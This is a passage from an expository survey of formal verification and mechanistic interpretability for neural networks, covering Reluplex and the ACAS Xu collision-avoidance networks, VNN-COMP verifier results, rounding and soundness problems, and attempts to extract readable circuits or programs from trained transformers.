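Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues accept that nobody can prove what will happen in the physical world, but they argue that one can prove an agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be wrong. Accident investigators similarly ask whether a human pilot made a bad decision or a reasonable one based on a faulty instrument. For an agent, the answer helps engineers decide whether to repair its plans or its radar. Finding the answer requires a program that separates decisions from sensing, as these agents do.

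### A neural network as the controller

Engineers still use SPIN for this kind of work. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes SPIN models of important parts of ICAROUS, a system for controlling such aircraft. But some robots now rely on trained neural networks, which have no written plans to check. In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (2025), Attala, Yan and colleagues at the University of York put a network into the same formal model as the ordinary software around it.

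This approach uses a process algebra, a notation for describing a system as processes that exchange messages, with laws for working out what those processes can do together. An engineer draws the robot's control software as a diagram, and a tool converts the diagram into processes. Each artificial neuron becomes a process that receives numbers from the previous layer, combines them and sends on the result.

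Their example is a controller for a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The conventional controller calculates a correction from the error in the vehicle's angle and the change in that error. The researchers compared it with a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The conventional controller served as the specification. For the same inputs, the network's output had to be within a fixed tolerance of the conventional controller's, and any other messages had to match exactly.

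With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they verified a tolerance of 0.085. The proof divides the input range into 100 intervals. The conventional controller's output rises steadily with its inputs, so within an interval it stays between its values at the two ends. If these values are 0.50 and 0.52, the network's output must lie between 0.52 − 0.085 = 0.435 and 0.50 + 0.085 = 0.585, because every number in that range is within 0.085 of everything from 0.50 to 0.52. The neural-network verifier Marabou searches each interval for an input that puts the network's output outside these limits. The theorem prover Isabelle supports the general argument that the network meets the specification if there are no such inputs. People still have to do some of the steps between the tools by hand.

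The proof compares the two controllers on the same inputs, so it does not show that the Segway stays upright. A slightly different correction tilts the vehicle differently, which changes the next inputs. Showing that the Segway keeps its balance would require a model of its motion, which the proof does not include.

The method also requires a conventional program that already does the network's task. The York researchers had one for balancing, and they limit this part of their work to networks used for control rather than recognition. Nobody has an exact conventional program for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, so a proof about such a network needs a different specification.

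## What can be proved about a neural network?

Most neural networks, unlike the one for the Segway, have no conventional program to serve as a specification. A trained network consists of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of examples. But it is still an exact mathematical function, so one can prove properties of it if someone can specify them.

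### From one region to another

A network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. For a whole layer,

V<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(W<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i−1</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>)

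where V<sub>i−1</sub> and V<sub>i</sub> are the values in the previous layer and this one, W<sub>i</sub> holds the weights and B<sub>i</sub> the constants. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the property to prove:

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Here Φ is the network, X is a region of inputs and S is a set of unacceptable outputs. X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and S every output that means the pilot should carry on. The notation is much like Hoare's, with the network in place of the program between the precondition and the postcondition. A network of this kind has no loops, so the proof doesn't need an invariant, but the number of cases makes it difficult.

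### Bounds and splits

Consider a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One of the two terms is always 0, so the output is never more than 1. A verifier can try to prove this with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each value from the ranges before it:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x).
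3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. Step 3 adds the largest values of the two neurons, although one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1. The remedy is to split the problem at x = 0 and treat each half separately:

| | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

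Every input is in one of the halves, so the output never exceeds 1. Researchers call the layer-by-layer calculation "bound propagation". Branch and bound means splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, repeatedly if necessary. A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or treat the cases where a particular neuron is active (its total is positive) and inactive separately. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports that input as a counterexample.

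With tighter bounds, the verifier needs fewer splits. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so the two neurons in the example are at most (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and the upper bound on the sum is exactly 1, without any splitting.

Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If the verifier treats the neurons separately, it needs a line above the first and a line below the second, and the best upper bound it can get is 0.5. If the input range is split at 0, both neurons are exactly linear on each side and the bound is 0. This example is artificial, but many partial cancellations in a large network can make the bounds very loose.

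Other verifiers enclose the possible values in geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which also represent how the values of different neurons are related. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains the principle behind all these methods. The verifier replaces each step of the network with a step on simple shapes that are guaranteed to contain every true result. If every point in the final shape is acceptable, so is every output.

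If part of the shape is unacceptable, the property may still be true, because there may be no real outputs in that part. Without further analysis, a verifier has to answer "unknown" in this case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

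### Why some networks defeat every method

Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may require the verifier to split the problem into two cases. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A good verifier avoids most of them, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for many famous problems for which no one has found any.

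Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one part of the clause is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If no part is true, the result is 0. A last neuron adds up the results for all the clauses, so for a puzzle with 20 clauses, asking whether the network can ever output 20 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (Further neurons force each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

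This worst case, like Ginsberg's for rule bases, may be rare in practice. The puzzle network was built to be hard to verify, and a network trained for a practical job may be much easier.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and his colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

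Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between the ones they had tested.

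Reluplex writes the network as a set of equations and looks for values that violate the property. At first it lets some neurons break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five attempts at repair. Often, splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
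|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
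| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

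Another property, not in the table, required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 networks. People who examined the violations judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The verifier had helped them find that the specification needed correcting.

These proofs cover only the advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

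### Nine years later

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools in July 2026.

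Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds. Reluplex had found no answer to the question about strong turns, but the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a violation in 0.37 seconds. It needed about a third of a second for the "weak left" property, which had taken Reluplex 11 hours. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once, but tighter bounds also reduce the number of cases.

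The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other problems:

| Networks | Weights in the largest | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

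In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The French tool PyRAT solved 2,679, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, 2,637. The best tools all combined straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

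The 94 per cent cannot be generalised to all neural networks, because people choose problems that tools have a reasonable chance of solving within the time limit, and in several sets they also remove the easiest ones. The results also do not show that most networks behave well. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of those properties.

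The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, and a small region of inputs leaves few neurons undecided. In an earlier test at one point in the inputs of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 made no difference to the advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

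Researchers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the six image classifiers of this type in the competition labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8, the two figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

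### Transformers

Large language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify because it multiplies calculated values together and uses more complicated functions than ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition are very small, with two or three layers, and one component was replaced with another that is easier to analyse. They label only about 60 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

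*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends verification to the language models BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. GPT-2 chooses each next piece of text from a vocabulary of 50,257. The method is meant to certify that a model's choice stays the same when the input changes slightly. For BERT-tiny, the changes are to the numbers that represent the words, not to the words themselves.

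The certificates depend on a safety multiplier, which widens the estimated range of outputs. With a smaller multiplier, some certificates were false. When the researchers set it to 2, they found no false certificates in 450 trials, but the share of cases they could certify fell from 54 to 40 per cent at one size of change. This is useful evidence, but it is closer to testing than to proof. Even if the trials were independent, about one certificate in 150 could still be false. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and is far smaller than today's leading models. The certificate covers a single choice of text, whereas people mostly worry about what a model does over a long conversation.

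### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The answer "proved" is much harder to check, and the competition has no list of correct answers for most of its problems, so it accepts "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, which discourages guessing but does not rule it out. One tool, SobolBox, answers "proved" after sampling many inputs and searching for extreme outputs. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox got full marks on two sets of problems.

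Ladner and colleagues count the results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These totals combine false alarms, which waste engineers' time, with false proofs, which may put a faulty network into an aircraft.

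If every verifier makes the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such mistakes by planting counterexamples. It trains 26 networks to be wrong at 206 chosen inputs but right almost everywhere around them, so that the usual quick searches would miss those inputs. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of these cases must have a bug. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of problems based on this idea for the 2026 competition, and their tool's only incorrect result in the main part was on that set. Another set converts logic puzzles with known solutions into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, but a deliberately simple tool got 14 wrong.

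Such checks matter for the most surprising result of the competition. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, answered "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool did so for 123. The designers of that set had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also get a perfect score. On the classifiers for 100 kinds of object, ACT proved only 35 properties, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it made mistakes elsewhere. It may have a real advantage on transformers, but its perfect score is not good evidence of one until somebody tests it on transformers with planted counterexamples.

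A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check each step. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

### The network on paper and the network in the machine

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers treat the weights and values as exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup>, which equals 1. A computer using the common double-precision format can get 0 if it adds first, because the format has no room for the extra 1 after 2<sup>53</sup>. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

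A neuron that performed this sum would output 1 on paper but might output 0 in practice. The result can also vary between machines, because they may add the same numbers in a different order. A proof that the output is always 1 would be mathematically correct but useless to the engineer. Fetzer made the same point in 1988 about the instruction x := x + 1.

One response is to verify the program code that carries out the network's arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by translating networks into the programming language C and checking them with general software verifiers, which can model the rounding exactly. But half of the verifiers it tested gave wrong answers too often to ignore, and they could not yet handle large networks.

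Rounding had also led to contradictory results in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof.

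For most inputs, the rounding error is far too small to change the answer. It matters when the two highest scores are almost equal. An engineer can allow for this by requiring the winning score to lead by more than any possible rounding error, but then someone has to prove a limit on that error for the machine running the network.

### Specifying a pedestrian

The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "close and directly ahead" by giving a range for each. The inputs from a camera are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and no list of ranges can specify which images contain a pedestrian. A network that detects pedestrians therefore has no independent statement of the right answer, as with Rushby's programs for classifying aircraft.

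Researchers therefore start from a photograph that a person has labelled, and require that small changes to the photograph do not change the label. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each value.

This covers far more images than anyone could test. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are 3<sup>3072</sup> possible pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits, but they all look the same to a person. If the camera turns slightly or a cloud covers the sun, many values will change by much more than one step. One set of problems in the competition allows the camera to move, but only by tiny amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set and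 found violations of six.

A robust network can also be wrong. If it takes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof of robustness at that photograph only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all the nearly identical ones. The figure of 66 per cent for the specially trained classifier therefore counts only images that it also labels correctly. This is still a percentage of the test images, and whether it holds on a real street depends on how well those images represent what the camera will see, which is a statistical question.

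One cannot require a classifier's label to survive small changes at every possible input, because a network that uses two labels has to switch between them somewhere, and almost identical images will lie on either side of that boundary. Katz and colleagues proposed a weaker global requirement, that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the scores. To check it, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, and in 2017 this worked only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that people are still working on the problem.

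Language raises a similar difficulty. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant for tasks such as detecting when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be proved is that the network gives every point in the box the same label. But another rewording may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies the numbers.

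A second network can be used to define the inputs that a proof covers. In one set of problems, this network draws road scenes from a requested distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the proof must show that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This is much closer to what a driver cares about than changes in brightness are. But the proof covers only scenes that the drawing network can produce, so if that network never draws fog, the proof does not apply in fog.

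Some obstacles came from the specification language. The competition's original format could not express comparisons between two networks or trigonometric functions. To check whether predictions for an electricity grid respected physical limits, researchers had to build the calculation of those limits into the network itself. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues criticized such limitations in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), as did others, and the competition introduced a more expressive format in 2026. Researchers can specify more properties in the new format, but they still cannot use it to define what counts as a pedestrian.

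In practice, the most convincing specifications are partial ones about quantities with a clear meaning, such as speed, height or voltage. They resemble Rushby's minimum competency requirements. When the inputs are pixels, a partial specification can be very weak. The competition's object-detection problems, for example, require only that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object after a small change to the image. A detector could meet this requirement while also reporting pedestrians who are not there, which might cause a car that relied on it to brake unnecessarily.

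Katz and colleagues wanted automatic verification because people could not understand the structure of large networks. Reluplex made 548,496 splits in 50 hours to prove one property of one ACAS Xu network. Reading them all would still not show an engineer how the network determines when to turn.

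## Can a readable structure be recovered from a trained network?

Swartout's XPLAIN could justify its advice because it recorded its reasons while writing the program. Training leaves no record of the method a network ends up using, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards by identifying what each part of the network computes. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this verb is in the past tense". They also look for circuits, which are groups of parts that together produce some behaviour. Some researchers hope to use what they find in proofs, since a proof that exploits how a network works might not need half a million splits.

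### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers whose task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and on average the models were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

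Each network has a single attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. The head divides its attention among the four numbers according to their size, and the network outputs the number that gets the most. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its share, relative to the others' shares, by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the head gives about 92 per cent of its attention to 40, 8 per cent to 38 and almost none to the others. The order of the numbers has little effect on the result.

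The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs". Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing so, and measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic a computer has to do for it. These are the average results for three of them:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
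| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 16.8 million. It requires no understanding of how the network works, but it would be infeasible for a network that takes whole pages as input.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the answer stays 40 when certain positions in an input are all 12s, and also when they are all 7s, then it stays 40 for any mixture of 12s and 7s in those positions. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 such combinations, and the proof assumes the worst order for each one.

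The sub-cubic proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results. As with bound propagation, these worst cases may be impossible together. Suppose one quantity is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another is within 1 of 0 in case A and within 1 of 10 in case B. The separate minimums add up to −1. Adding the second quantity's average in each case to the first gives 10 in both cases, and the remaining uncertainty lowers the minimum only to 9. This trick requires knowing which quantity varies with what. Without it, the proved accuracy fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

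To measure how much understanding a proof used, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves 2<sup>30</sup>, one for each of 64 output scores on each input. The cubic proof leaves 2<sup>14</sup>, and the shortest proofs leave 2<sup>12</sup> or 2<sup>13</sup>. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter, partly by construction, since a proof with fewer numbers to examine needs less arithmetic. A more informative result is that, among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

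The best evidence comes from comparing rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a new account of networks that learn, for example, to combine rearrangements of four objects. A proof based on this account gave tighter bounds with less computation than proofs based on earlier accounts of the same networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

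### Small errors that add up

No explanation of these networks is complete. The table that determines how much attention each number gets consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, and the next strongest is about 600 times weaker. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately to save computation, they had to assume that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way. The error bound was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

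If 100 unrelated leftovers each add or subtract 1, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless somebody can say why they cancel. The problem gets worse with depth. If each layer can multiply the error it receives by K and adds a new error of δ, the bound grows as

ε<sub>l</sub> = K ε<sub>l−1</sub> + δ

With K = 2, δ = 0.01 and no initial error, ε is 0.01 after one layer and about 10 after ten. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggested that researchers might have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

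Their networks also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that larger transformers have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) used a formal proof to explain such a layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. But people still had to devise a proof by hand for every new task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could automate this in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that describes all the layers of the first with a single list of features. The paper gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, and examines a story-writing model with 33 million weights. The method gives meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons. For the whole model, the errors grow as in the formula above, and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about performance.

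### Turning a network into Python

A readable program could replace the network altogether, and then one could apply the older methods of proof to the program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
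2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does.
3. It records the state of the memory at every step and looks for clusters.
4. It treats each cluster as a combination of bits or whole numbers, finds the simplest formulas that lead from one to the next, and writes them out in Python.

For adding two binary numbers, the memory fell into four clusters, which stood for two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. In words, the resulting program was:

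```
carry := 0
for each pair of digits, from the right:
    write 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1,
        otherwise write 0
    carry := 1 if at least two of the three are 1, otherwise 0
```

The program recovered from the network adds numbers by the method children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those in the test data. The proof applies only to the program, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

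MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had made the problem easier by dropping every task that the networks could not learn perfectly. The tasks also involved only bits and whole numbers, so a network's memory could fall into a limited number of clusters. MIPS found no formula when noise put a few wrong entries in the table of steps. It also failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in deciding which of two numbers had appeared more often. Another task it failed was finding the largest number so far, which is close to the task that Gross and colleagues studied.

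Two years later, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did something similar for small transformers. RASP is a programming language that mirrors the operations of a transformer. They first translate the whole network into RASP, then delete everything that makes little difference. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. However, they count a translation as successful if it agrees with the network on 90 per cent of inputs, so a proof about the three lines might not hold for the network on the other 10 per cent.

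Researchers have replaced only parts of large language models with readable programs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict which words each attention head draws on. When they substituted programs for a quarter of the heads in three models, the largest with 3 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. In one of the models, though, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were involved. The programs also leave out what a head does with the information it retrieves.

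### Networks trained to be readable

Recovering a readable structure from a trained network is difficult partly because a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this during training (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

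They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without harming its performance, and called what remained the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" network that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

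Another circuit decides whether a list is nested and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. With invented numbers, two brackets in ten symbols give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 40 symbols give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. This correct prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than the circuit's size is. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

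A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to match the leading models. They also struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this is still difficult. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used sparse networks with 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but even the sparsest kept a tenth of its weights.

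Limiting how many neurons are active at once may take less computation. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer network on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron in a sample, then used it to predict which other passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense network that predicted the stories equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. Special training may also be less necessary than people thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits in ordinary language models can be described with as few neurons as features extracted by a popular interpretability tool.

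### Does the circuit do what the network does?

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the whole network performs it. To test for this, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, and the network could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed.

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the small circuits but shows that the first test is too easy to pass. The post describes a search for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern that makes no sense in English. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that predicted the intended word more than 95 per cent of the time. Choosing which parts to remove had created a behaviour that the network did not have.

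The author also studied sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used to find the circuit, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names are male or both are female. The full network was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. The experiments set the removed parts to zero instead of their averages, and the author concedes that averages might have given more faithful, though much larger, circuits.

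Gross and colleagues point out that a compact proof is a stricter version of the same test, because it sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values possible. A circuit that works only through a lucky choice of what to remove would fail. This strictness also explains why the bounds for larger networks are so poor. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. The guarantee is exact but holds only within that region.

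Other researchers test the tools on networks whose workings they already know. In one test, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that a widely used tool can describe a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. The description predicts the right outputs but misrepresents how the network computes them.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many of a network's individual weights can be explained. They had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, then checked the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse network, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helped, but the remaining 85 per cent of the weights sampled in the sparse network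 had no reliable short description of this kind.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) went furthest in combining a readable circuit with a proof. In a network the size of GPT-2, Somani verified a circuit with three connections that chooses the right closing quotation mark for 1,280 prompts. Running the circuit would have been enough to check those answers, but the proof also covers every small disturbance to the numbers that feed the final choice. The original network did not contain this circuit, so Somani had to replace an attention head with a written program and adjust the weights around it. In earlier trials on a tiny network, further training restored performance by routing the computation around the program, leaving it in place but unused. For the nearly identical task of matching brackets, the only exact circuit he found in the large network used all 144 attention heads.

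### Networks with no short description

That last result may mean that the search missed a simpler method, or that the network has none. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Such a network would be a Type 2 theory in Marr's sense.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence about when a trained network has a short description. They trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Where networks coped with the longer strings, they extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 simple artificial languages. They extracted none for the three tasks and three languages on which the networks failed. This suggests that a network which has learned a general method is more likely to have a readable one, and that the others may rely on a patchwork of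 heuristics, as an ad hoc program does. The link is imperfect, because extraction failed for five languages on which networks did generalise, although the extraction method may be to blame for some of those failures.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because the model learns from such varied text. They find it more plausible that the model contains short programs for particular jobs, such as copying a sequence. An engineer with a partial specification might need to understand only those programs.

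Gao and colleagues propose something similar for leading models. They would train a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, and only on a narrow subject such as deception. In a first trial, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, which made the dense network much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The correct quotation mark is easy to identify, but studying deception this way would first require someone to specify what counts as deceiving.

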